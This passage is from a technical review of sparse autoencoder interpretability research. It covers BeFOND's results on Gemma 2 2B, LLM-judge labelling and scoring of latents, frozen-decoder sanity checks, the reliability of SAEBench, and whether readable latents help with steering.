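A separate test gives more direct evidence for explaining away. When Vafaii and colleagues compressed the features into 256 dimensions and removed the interactions between latents, the match to the true directions was 0.28. Restoring only the interactions that suppress overlapping latents raised it to 0.69.

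### BeFOND on Gemma 2 2B

The tests on a real model used activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND and three other methods on 50 million tokens, and compared them with the Gemma Scope SAEs. One test measured how accurately a classifier could detect a concept from a single latent, averaged over 113 tasks. The other, RAVEL, measured whether an intervention could change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing the others. The results below are for dictionaries with 524,288 latents.

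| Method | Training tokens | Accuracy with one latent | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 0.773 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka | 50 million | 0.774 | 0.743 |
| Iterative inference with Adam | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |
| Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |

BeFOND's gain on RAVEL is large, and it also scored highest on that test at the three smaller widths. Its gain in detection is modest, and with five latents it is only 0.003 (0.817 compared with 0.814 for BatchTopK). BeFOND improved more than the ordinary SAEs as the dictionary grew. Its accuracy with one latent rose from 0.771 at 16,384 latents to 0.789 at 524,288, while BatchTopK's rose from 0.767 to 0.773.

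The fourth method in the table also infers each code iteratively but learns its dictionary with Adam, and it did worse than the one-pass SAEs on both tests. This fits Barin-Pacela and colleagues' conclusion that a better search is not enough without a better way to learn the directions.

BeFOND matched the Gemma Scope SAE's accuracy with one latent after about 6 million training tokens, compared with 8 billion, but this reduction of more than 1,000 times overstates its advantage. An ordinary BatchTopK SAE reached about the same accuracy with 50 million tokens, so this score doesn't require 8 billion. Wider Gemma Scope SAEs, with 65,000 and 131,000 latents, also did better than the one compared here, scoring 0.779 and 0.781, though BeFOND's final score exceeds both. BeFOND also received activations rescaled to have equal variance in every direction, using statistics from 500 million tokens.

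BeFOND also takes much more computing time per training token. On eight H200 GPUs, a million tokens took 989 seconds with BeFOND and 70 with BatchTopK at this width. Training BeFOND on 6 million tokens therefore takes about as long as training BatchTopK on 85 million, and BatchTopK needed fewer than that to reach the same accuracy. These times exclude collecting the activations, so BeFOND could still save time overall when running the language model takes most of the time. BeFOND's higher final scores, especially on RAVEL, are a stronger reason to use it than training speed.

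Neither test involves labels. BeFOND's latents record the probability that a feature is present, not its strength. Quirke and colleagues found very frequent, uninterpretable latents with binary codes. It is not yet known whether BeFOND avoids them, but a test with written labels could be used to find out.

### When one pass is enough

Most of the computation needed to find a code is multiplying vectors by the whole dictionary. The table gives rough estimates for one Gemma 2 2B activation and 65,536 latents. For comparison, running the language model takes about 2.6 billion multiplications per token.

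| Method | Passes over the dictionary | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Standard encoder | 1 | 0.15 billion |
| BeFOND, 10 steps | about 20 | 3 billion |
| Matching or gradient pursuit, 50 latents | about 50 | 8 billion |
| FISTA, 100 iterations | 100 to 200 | 15 to 30 billion |

A one-pass encoder adds about 6% to the compute needed to run the model, so it is the practical choice for monitoring live traffic or searching billions of tokens for examples of a latent. It also detects single concepts nearly as well as the alternatives. Even in BeFOND, concept-detection accuracy peaked after the first few steps, while RAVEL scores generally kept improving with more steps.

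Solving for the code makes more sense when a conclusion depends on a few activations, especially if several latents with similar directions fire together or the researcher plans to intervene on one of them. Running matching pursuit on 100 activations takes less than a trillion multiplications, which is very little work for a GPU. Latents that appear in the encoder's code but not in the solved one may be false positives caused by overlap between latents' directions. Agreement between the two codes is weaker evidence, because both depend on the same dictionary.

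Researchers who switch from the encoder to matching pursuit or FISTA would also have to test existing labels again before using them with the new codes, because the latents fire on somewhat different passages.

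## Labelling latents in words and scoring the labels

People can read a list of active latents only if each one has a label, which one language model usually writes from examples and another, the judge, tests. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, labelled latents this way in 90 SAEs. For latent 7,908 of a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, the label was "terms related to gravitational lensing and its effects in cosmology". (Gravitational lensing is the bending of light by massive objects.)

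### One latent in the SAEBench test

Wang and colleagues followed the procedure in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). For a latent such as 7,908, it works as follows:

1. Run the language model and the SAE on a large sample of text, about 2 million tokens in SAEBench, and record where the latent fires.
2. Cut out windows of 21 tokens, each with a central token and ten on either side. Take 12 windows around the latent's highest values, seven from its other activations (favouring the stronger ones), and ten at random.
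3. Show a language model ten of the highest windows and five of the others, with the tokens that activate the latent marked. The model writes a short description of when the latent fires, which becomes the label.
4. Shuffle the two remaining highest windows and the two remaining weaker ones with the ten random windows. Give all 14 to the judge without marks, along with the label. The judge lists the windows in which it expects the latent to fire.
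5. Compare the list with the latent's real values. A window counts as active if the latent exceeds 1% of its highest recorded value anywhere in it. The score is the share of the 14 windows that the judge classifies correctly.

SAEBench repeats this for 1,000 live latents, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and the average is the SAE's interpretability score.

This is a form of detection scoring, in which the judge decides only whether a latent fires somewhere in a passage. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, describe two alternatives. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the latent fires on a particular highlighted token. In simulation, the judge predicts the latent's value at a token, which takes much more compute. Fuzzing can catch some mistakes that detection misses. For example, if a latent fires only on the commas in astronomy papers, the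 label "astronomy" may do well in detection but not in fuzzing when the highlighted token is a noun.

### A floor of 71%

Most latents are inactive in nearly all random text. If a latent is inactive in all ten random windows, a judge that ignores the label and always answers "inactive" is right on 10 of the 14 windows, or 71%. This baseline is lower for latents that fire often. If a latent fires on 1% of tokens, independently from one token to the next, a random window has a 19% chance of being active, and the same judge would score about 58%. For a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens, the judge would score 70%.

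Scores near 0.85 are therefore less impressive than they look. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured an average of 0.839 for a standard Gemma Scope SAE. At that score, the judge classifies 11.7 windows correctly on average, only 1.7 more than if it always answered "inactive". This is 44% of the way from that floor to a perfect score. Chanin also estimated that two single runs must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful.

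The average also doesn't show which kind of mistake the judge makes. A judge would score 0.839 if it raised no false alarms but found fewer than half of the four active windows, or if it found all four but wrongly listed 2.3 of the ten random ones. A dictionary in which 44% of the latents have perfect labels and the rest have useless ones would get about the same average. Reporting accuracy separately for active and inactive windows would help to distinguish these cases.

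### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Suppose latent 7,908 fires only on gravitational lensing, and half of its active windows mention Einstein rings, the circles of light that lensing can produce. Suppose also that 2% of random windows are about physics, 30% contain technical terms, and none are about lensing. The table gives the scores of four possible labels if the judge applies each one perfectly. The first column of scores uses ten random windows, as SAEBench does, and the second replaces them with ten windows about other topics in physics.

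| Label | Ten random windows | Ten windows on other physics |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational lensing | 100% | 100% |
| Physics | 99% | 29% |
| Technical terms | 79% | 29% |
| Einstein rings | 86% | 86% |

With random windows, "physics" loses almost nothing, because the judge has little chance to apply it wrongly. "Einstein rings" loses 14 points, because each active window it misses lowers the score by 7. The standard test therefore gives higher scores to labels that are too broad than to those that are too narrow, and it lowers the score of a vague label only when the label fits a good deal of ordinary text. Some real labels are that vague, such as "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts", the label of one latent in Wang and colleagues' study.

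Hard negatives are passages that resemble a latent's examples but don't activate it. Broad labels score much lower when the test includes them. In November 2026, Gu, Beattie and colleagues published a test of this kind for vision models in *From Activation to Intervention*. For each of 1,000 latents, they chose five pairs of images that the vision model represented similarly but that activated the latent very differently. GPT-5.6 Terra then had to pick the image in each pair that activated the latent more.

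With only a text label, the model was right 59 to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It had written the labels itself from each latent's most activating images. Giving it those images instead of the label raised its accuracy by 0.6 to 5.9 percentage points, so the labels had lost some of the information in the images. Adding images with low activations raised accuracy by a further 1.7 to 6.9 points. The labels did worst on datasets of birds and cars, where categories differ in small details, and best on ImageNet, where categories are broader.

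This suggests an easy improvement to the usual pipeline. In SAEBench, the model that writes the label is given only windows in which the latent fires, so it has no evidence of where the concept stops. Adding some near misses, which are similar windows where the latent doesn't fire, could help it write "gravitational lensing" instead of "physics".

### Writing new text for a latent

A reader who sees the label "gravitational lensing" will probably assume that the latent fires on every passage about lensing. We can check this by having a language model write new passages from the label and counting how many activate the latent. This test is biased towards narrow labels, the opposite of detection with random windows. The broad label would score poorly because passages about physics in general would rarely activate latent 7,908, but the narrow label would get a perfect score because passages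 about Einstein rings would activate it every time. A label that does well on both tests is probably neither much too broad nor much too narrow.

But a low result on the new passages may mean either that the label is wrong or that the latent fails to fire where it should, as happens with absorption. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, removed this ambiguity by leaving out the label. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 passages that activated a latent and asked for ten new ones like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. In early trials, including a label in the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

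They applied the test to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Most latents did well, but some with excellent interpretability scores did not. Of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9, which requires 13 correct windows out of 14, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor passages do not seem to explain these failures. Human annotators, who did not know where the passages came from, compared 62 of the passages that had failed to activate a latent with its original examples. They rated 79% indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% for passages that did activate the latent. The results may still be too optimistic for the SAE as a whole, since Tian and colleagues had to exclude almost four fifths of the latents they sampled, mostly because a latent fired too rarely or stopped firing when they shortened its examples.

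Sensitivity and interpretability scores tend to move in opposite directions as dictionaries get wider. Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretability scores generally rose as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell with width in seven types of SAE. Latents in wider dictionaries may therefore be easier to describe but fire less reliably on inputs that match the description.

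Counterexamples can also improve a label. Suppose the first label for latent 7,908 is "physics", and the labelling model predicts that a passage on black holes will activate the latent. When the passage doesn't, the model narrows the label. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo et al., 2026) cites SAGE, an AI agent that repeats this cycle of proposing, testing and refining. The final score has to come from passages that weren't used to revise the label, since a label can fit every earlier counterexample and still fail on a new one.

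### What triggers a latent and what it does

A latent's effect on the model's output can differ from what makes it fire. Suppose a latent in a late layer fires on the word "San" in texts about California, and its direction makes "Francisco" more likely as the next word. Its trigger label would be "'San' in Californian place names", and its effect label would be "the next word is 'Francisco'". The trigger label is the useful one for searching a set of documents. The effect label is useful for predicting what happens when a researcher raises the latent's value. If the researcher did this while the model was writing a recipe, the model would become more likely to write "Francisco".

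Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested labels in both ways. The input test checks whether a label describes what activates the latent, and the output test checks whether it describes how the latent affects the model's output. They also wrote labels from a latent's effects on the output instead of from the text that activates it, and these labels were often more abstract. Combining both kinds of evidence gave the best results on both tests.

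In January 2026, Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, took this further by deriving triggers and effects from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. For latent i and each token t in the vocabulary, they compute

trigger score = eᵢ · wₜ

effect score = N(dᵢ) · uₜ

Here eᵢ is the vector of the latent's encoder weights, wₜ is the token's embedding, and dᵢ is the latent's dictionary direction. N is the normalisation the model applies before its last step, and uₜ is the vector the last step uses to score t as the next token. The tokens with the highest scores act as a rough label. For one latent at layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, the tokens with the highest effect scores include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "coldest".

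Many latents have no such clear list. Liu and Deng counted a list as coherent if its top tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents in the first layers had coherent effects, but more than half did in the last layer. Coherent triggers became rarer in later layers and had nearly disappeared after the first third of the model. Early latents therefore mostly recognise particular tokens, while late ones mostly predict them. In the two Gemma 2 models, which use the same vectors to embed and predict tokens, the two analyses gave similar results, and on average about a quarter of latents had coherent effects. The shares depend on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose, but the patterns across layers held under other settings.

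They checked the effect scores by setting latents to zero on the prompts that activated them most. This changed the score of the associated token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for latents with directions of the same length but no coherent list. The later layers therefore didn't cancel the effects the weights predicted. However, the effect score covers only a latent's direct influence on the next token. A latent in a middle layer may work by changing which earlier tokens an attention head reads from, and no list of tokens would show that.

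Because the SAEBench score tests only what triggers a latent, it's a weak guide to how well latents can steer a model. Across their 90 SAEs, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.30 between the interpretability score and success at steering. In a pair of SAEs, the one with the higher interpretability score is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they used only the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, the correlation disappeared.

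### SAEVerbalizer

A trained language model can also write a label from the latent's direction without seeing any text that activates it. Meng and colleagues published a method for this, SAEVerbalizer, in August 2026. Like the verbaliser in a natural language autoencoder, their model receives a vector along with a fixed prompt. At one layer, the method changes the activation h at each of the prompt's last four tokens to

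h + 0.2 n d

where d is the latent's direction, with length 1, and n is the average length of the four activations. The later layers then generate a label of up to 15 tokens. Meng and colleagues trained those layers on as many as 48,000 latents with existing labels, which other language models had written from activating text for Neuronpedia, a public database of latents.

They tested the method on latents that weren't used in training, and had a judge decide whether each new label agreed with the existing one. The table gives the agreement rate for the best version, which used Gemma 3 27B, and for the same model before training.

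| Test latents | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Existing label met the standard for training data | 1.6% | 52.3% |
| Existing label met a stricter standard | 1.2% | 56.1% |
| Stricter standard, from the start of the dictionary | 2.5% | 80.5% |

The latents at the start of this dictionary tend to be more general, because its training included a Matryoshka loss. Without further training, the same verbaliser also worked on a second, narrower dictionary for the same layer, with agreement of 56.5 to 65.9%. It did much worse at later layers. At layer 53, the best version agreed with 24.5 to 51.5% of the existing labels.

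These figures don't show that the new labels are better than example-based ones, or even that they are correct. The judge counted two labels as matching if one was a broader version of the other or if they were closely associated, so "physics" would match "gravitational lensing". Vague labels pass this test more easily than any other in this section. Meng and colleagues also didn't measure whether the new labels predict when latents fire, which a detection test with hard negatives could measure.

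The test latents were also carefully selected and unusually easy to label, so the 80.5% agreement rate on them is weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random latents from another layer of the same model and found no coherent pattern in the activating text for 155 of them. The existing label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label.

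In some cases, the new label does seem better. Neuronpedia labels one latent "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the token that activates it most is always "forever", which is the label SAEVerbalizer gave. The method can also label latents in a new dictionary without collecting activating text for each one. But it uses only the latent's direction, which doesn't determine when the latent fires. In the absorption example, the "starts with S" latent keeps the direction s and only its encoder weights change, so SAEVerbalizer would give it the same label whether or not it fires on "snake".

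### Scoring without labels

A low detection score may come from a bad label or from a latent that has no clear pattern to describe. To distinguish these cases, Paulo and Belrose give the judge no label and ask it to find the intruder among five 32-token passages. Four passages activate the latent at similar strengths, and the fifth activates other latents but not this one. A random guess would be correct 20% of the time.

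Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents from a small language model and were right 65% of the time on average. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise the pattern, they recognised it about 56% of the time. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores and were usually somewhat lower, so the model probably wasn't relying on patterns too obscure for people to notice. A version of the test that takes much less compute, using a small embedding model to measure the similarity of passages, had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human scores.

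Intruder detection doesn't use labels, so vague labels can't affect its scores. But a latent that responds to a broad theme can still score highly. Nearly every passage activates some other latent, so the intruder usually isn't similar to the passages that activate the latent being tested, and a latent for physics could score as well as one for gravitational lensing. A latent can also score highly if people recognise its pattern but can't put it into words. Paulo and Belrose see this as an advantage, since they consider a latent interpretable if a person grasps intuitively when it fires. It's less helpful to someone who wants to read an explanation.

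They also used the task to test whether a latent means the same thing at different strengths. In this version, all five passages activated the latent, but one at a different strength from the rest. When four activated it strongly and one weakly, Llama 3.1 70B identified the weak one 51% of the time. Many latents therefore fire weakly on text that is recognisably different from the text they fire strongly on. SAEBench bases its labels mainly on the strongest windows, so a label may not fit the weaker ones.

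### Concepts that people have annotated

A dataset that people have already annotated can supply the concepts. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used photographs of birds with annotated attributes such as breast pattern, and everyday scenes with annotated objects. For each concept, they looked for the latents whose firing best matched the annotations by F1 score, which is lower when a latent fires on too many images or too few. Allowing up to three latents per concept gave consistently better matches than allowing one, because a dictionary may split a concept into several latents.

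A latent can match an annotation for the wrong reason. For example, a latent that fires on leaves may match "spotted breast" if birds with spotted breasts usually appear against leaves. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute, and tested whether the matched latents changed as expected. Suppose changing a solid breast to a spotted one raises the share of images in which a "spotted" latent fires from 20% to 70%, and lowers the share for a "solid" latent from 60% to 30%. The score is the first change minus the second, 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. Untrained SAEs scored near zero, as they should.

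These pairs are very hard negatives because the bird, its pose and the background stay the same. With TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, the match with the annotations kept improving as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but the response to edited images peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Dictionaries of moderate size gave the best compromise between the two.

Human annotations remove the need for a language model to write or judge labels, but they cover only concepts that someone chose to record. A latent for an unrecorded property, such as a photograph's sharpness, can't get credit from this test, even if anyone could easily name the property.

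## What a high interpretability score shows

A high interpretability score means that a judge can use the labels to predict fairly well where the latents fire. Researchers often draw the stronger conclusion that the dictionary has found features the model uses, or that its latents will be useful. That conclusion would be reasonable if bad dictionaries got low scores. In 2026, several groups tested whether they do by building dictionaries with known defects.

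### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation was a sum of directions, 20 on average, drawn from a list of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. They trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number active.

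In the more realistic of two versions, feature frequencies had a long tail, with the most common feature appearing in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three in a million. The four SAEs each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were common. At these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all firings, so a dictionary can reconstruct most of the variance without recovering the other features.

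In the other version, all features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its fixed number of active latents allows fewer alternative solutions.

We can't infer from these percentages what share of a real model's features an SAE finds, because the artificial data were very crowded. Recovering these codes takes about 20 × ln(3,200/20), or 101 dimensions, by the rough formula behind Barin-Pacela and colleagues' estimate of 920 dimensions, and the data had 100. Results also depend on the training recipe, as they did for BatchTopK in Vafaii and colleagues' benchmark. But the experiment shows that explained variance can't distinguish a dictionary that has found the features from one that hasn't.

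### SAEs with frozen random parts

Nobody has a list of true features for a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues instead trained SAEs that were unable to learn some of what an SAE is supposed to learn. They used three designs:

- The Frozen Decoder SAE keeps every dictionary direction at its random starting value. The encoder can still learn when each latent should fire and how strongly.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder SAE lets each direction move, but its cosine with the random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder is free to learn.
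- The Frozen Encoder SAE keeps the encoder's weights random, so each latent responds to a random projection of the activation. Training can still adjust the firing threshold and the dictionary.

The table gives results, averaged over three runs, for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Random guessing would score 0.5 on concept detection. The last column gives scores on RAVEL, which tests whether one attribute of an entity can be changed without changing others.

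| SAE | Explained variance | Concept detection, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The abstract gives interpretability scores of 0.87 for the frozen baselines and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The detailed results give 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder. The Frozen Encoder did far worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

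The difference between the baselines matters because the interpretability score depends only on where a latent fires, which the encoder alone determines. Freezing the decoder therefore leaves the part that the score measures free to learn. Chanin showed this more directly by shuffling the dictionary directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent contributed another latent's direction to the reconstruction. The interpretability score stayed at 0.790, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. An SAE with the same sparsity but random weights throughout had an interpretability score of 0.694, about what a judge gets by always answering "inactive". So the score can detect an encoder that has learned nothing, but it doesn't measure the dictionary.

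The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than its name suggests. If r is a latent's starting direction and f is a true feature perpendicular to it, training can move the latent to 0.8r + 0.6f. This direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random start has almost no chance of being close enough for the latent to align fully with a given feature, but every latent can align partially. Their runs with a tighter limit are better evidence, because a minimum cosine of 0.95 with the starting direction limits a latent's cosine with a perpendicular feature to about 0.31. The SAE still scored 0.637 on concept detection and 0.681 on RAVEL under that limit.

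The abstract's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. Across two models, three layers in total and two architectures, the fully trained SAE did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept detection and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. It also explained more variance in all 30. Frozen versions of TopK also did nearly as well as the trained version, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude from this that TopK's success on artificial data doesn't carry over to real models. But if these tests can't measure whether a dictionary has found the true features, they can't show that TopK failed to find them.

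Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on each test. That seems worthwhile, since a score of 0.90 means much less when a nearly random dictionary gets 0.87.

### Language models with random weights

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues cite *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), which found interpretable SAE latents in untrained transformers.

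Even in a model with random weights, the activation for "bridge" contains the embedding of "bridge" and differs from the activation for "river". An SAE can therefore learn a latent that fires on "bridge", and a judge who reads the label "the word 'bridge'" will predict it well. The label correctly describes the text that activates the latent, but it gives no information about what the model has learned.

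The relevant figure for a trained model is how much higher its latents score than latents from the same architecture with random weights. This comparison may still miss a difference, because a dictionary of single words and one of abstract concepts can have the same average score. Researchers would also need to compare the kinds of labels that the two models' latents receive.

### How reliable the benchmark is

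Chanin's May 2026 audit of SAEBench checked its tests in three ways. First, Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The standard deviation of the interpretability score was 0.004, so the scores from two single runs must differ by at least about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. When Chanin used the same 1,000 latents every time, the standard deviation fell to 0.002, so much of the noise comes from which latents the test samples.

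The gap between 0.87 and 0.90 would exceed that threshold, but Korznikov and colleagues scored only 200 latents per SAE, in a single run. Sampling noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so the threshold for their test would be roughly 0.036, larger than the 0.03 gap. The gap may be real, but one run can't establish that, and even a real gap of this size would be small. Half of their test passages activated the latent, so guessing would score 0.50. The trained SAE gets 80% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and the frozen one gets 74%.

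For the second check, Chanin tested whether the scores could separate SAEs as training progressed. One set of SAEs consisted of four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many prefixes they used at each training step, with three training runs for each version. If a test is useful for choosing between designs, its scores should vary more between versions than between runs of the same version or between nearby points in training. Only 7 of 34 metrics separated the versions reliably:

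- four measures of reconstruction and of how many latents were alive
- concept detection on 113 tasks with one latent and with five
- the main RAVEL score

The choice of version accounted for 16% of the variance in the interpretability score, below the 20% that Chanin required for reliable evidence. On a second set, of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs chosen to be very different from one another, the score varied 1.8 times as much between SAEs as between checkpoints of one SAE. For squared error, the ratio was 14.2.

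The last check used artificial data, where the true directions are known. Concept detection scores tracked how well a dictionary matched those directions, but scores on two intervention tests did not do so reliably. On the test of removing a spurious correlation from a classifier, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On the test of disrupting one class without affecting others, scores at the usual setting had no correlation with how well dictionaries matched the true directions, and scores at other settings got worse as training went on. Chanin advises against comparing SAEs with either test.

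Matryoshka SAEs and C2R had their largest gains in interventions on these same two tests, so the main evidence for them is the direct measurements of absorption.

Chanin couldn't apply this last check to the interpretability score, because artificial features have no text to base a label on. The audit therefore shows how noisy the score is, but not whether it rises as a dictionary gets closer to the true features.

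### The latents that dominate a code

The average interpretability score gives every latent the same weight, although a reader meets some latents far more often than others. In October 2026, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, proposed judging a dictionary as a set of "atomic interpretable units", the basic parts from which people build explanations. Ideally, concepts and latents would correspond one to one. They derive five requirements from this aim:

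1. No two latents represent the same concept.
2. Every concept has a latent.
3. Each latent represents one concept.
4. No latents are dead.
5. Few latents are active at once.

The usual interpretability score measures only the third requirement. Researchers can't check the second directly in a language model because there is no complete list of concepts, so they use reconstruction as a substitute.

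Zhang and Wang test the third requirement with their own method, DAME. They first measure each latent's dominance by dividing its value by the sum of all latent values for the same activation, then averaging the result over many activations. They sort the latents into four groups by dominance and sample from each. For each sampled latent, the judge sees a label and three passages that activate the latent weakly, moderately and strongly, and has to rank the passages by how strongly they activate it, which random guessing would get right one time in six.

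This test can catch errors that a yes-or-no question misses. For 80 artificial latents, Zhang and Wang compared a correct label with one that swapped the latent's strong and moderate triggers. DAME scored the correct label higher for all 80, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22.

When DAME was applied to more than 600 SAEs, the judge got the order right on average 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap was larger for BatchTopK SAEs, where accuracy rose from 61.5% in the most dominant quarter to 69.9% in the least dominant. The gap wasn't significant for Gated or JumpReLU SAEs, possibly because those had more active latents.

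Dominant latents were also more likely to have near-duplicates. Two latents counted as redundant if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter of latents had 1.64 times as many redundant partners per latent as the average. Zhang and Wang describe one pair from an SAE for Pythia-160M. One latent fired on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose". One fired 316 times and the other 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Yet their directions had a cosine of 0.74, and adding either direction to the activation raised the model's score for the word "aim" by a similar amount. Both labels could get high scores without showing that the latents have much the same effect.

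The difference of 2.3 points in average accuracy is modest. Zhang and Wang describe the dominant latents as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation, but they measure the size of the latents' values, not their effect on the output. Massive activations show that a large component of an activation may matter very little to the model's predictions. The practical advice still makes sense. If a few latents appear in most explanations, researchers should check their labels separately instead of relying on an average over the whole dictionary.

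### Whether readable latents are more useful

The October 2025 study by Wang and colleagues is the most systematic test of whether interpretability predicts usefulness. It tested 90 SAEs across three language models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity. To measure steering, the researchers added a latent's direction to the activation while the model answered an instruction. A judge then gave the text three ratings, each from 0 to 2, for expressing the latent's concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

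The overall rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.30, but it varied widely with sparsity. Among the sparsest SAEs, with an L0 of about 50, it was 0.54. It fell to 0.18 at an L0 of 160 and was slightly negative at the two densest settings. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs of similar sparsity, the average correlation was 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. Some of the overall correlation may therefore exist only because sparsity affects both scores.

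Choosing the right latents made much more difference. When Wang and colleagues selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, the average steering score at least doubled on every model, for instance from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B. The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain from this selection was −0.07. They present this as evidence that interpretability doesn't matter for the best steering latents, but an SAE that already steers well may have less to gain, so a correlation with the gain can't show that.

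SAEs look worse when compared with methods that don't use a dictionary. Chanin summarises the main comparisons. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports 113 classification tasks on which SAE latents failed to beat raw activations. The SAE classifiers did worse even when training examples were scarce, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. A short list of meaningful latents might have helped in these conditions by making it harder for the classifier to learn accidental patterns. A Google DeepMind team got a similar result on a safety-related task.

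*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the main comparison of steering methods, found that SAE latents steered models less well than both prompting and the difference between average activations with and without the concept. Calculating that difference takes almost no compute and doesn't require a dictionary.

A latent with an accurate label can still lose such a comparison. Suppose the best direction for detecting a concept is (0.6, 0.8), and the dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), each correctly labeled. The closer latent, (0, 1), has a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with the best direction. A supervised method uses examples of the concept to find that direction, whereas the SAE fixed its directions before anyone named the concept. This fits the argument in *Position* that such failures count against SAEs mainly when the user already knows the concept.

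### Dictionaries that differ between runs

If labels describe the model rather than one particular SAE, a second training run should find mostly the same latents. In a separate 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30% of latents were shared between runs that were identical except for their random seed.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents had a strict one-to-one match in the reference dictionary after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on less data were close to the reference SAEs in reconstruction and concept detection. The interpretability score didn't rise consistently with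 more data, and in several settings it fell. Two dictionaries can therefore have similar scores while sharing few latents.

The choice of training data also affected the interpretability score. When Ghosh and colleagues selected activations to be as different from one another as possible, instead of at random, the score improved in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was generally worse. A researcher who looked only at this score would prefer the dictionary that represents typical activations less accurately.

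Some of the instability may be harmless. Ghosh and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues, who found that different dictionaries span similar spaces, and Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable latents carry little information and lie in small subspaces that do recur. For example, one run might represent a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Both runs found the same plane, but no latent from one has a cosine above 0.8 with a latent from the other. The plane could be real even if the choice of directions inside it is arbitrary. In that case, an explanation in terms of the plane would carry over to another dictionary even though the labels of its individual latents would not.

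### Features that recur

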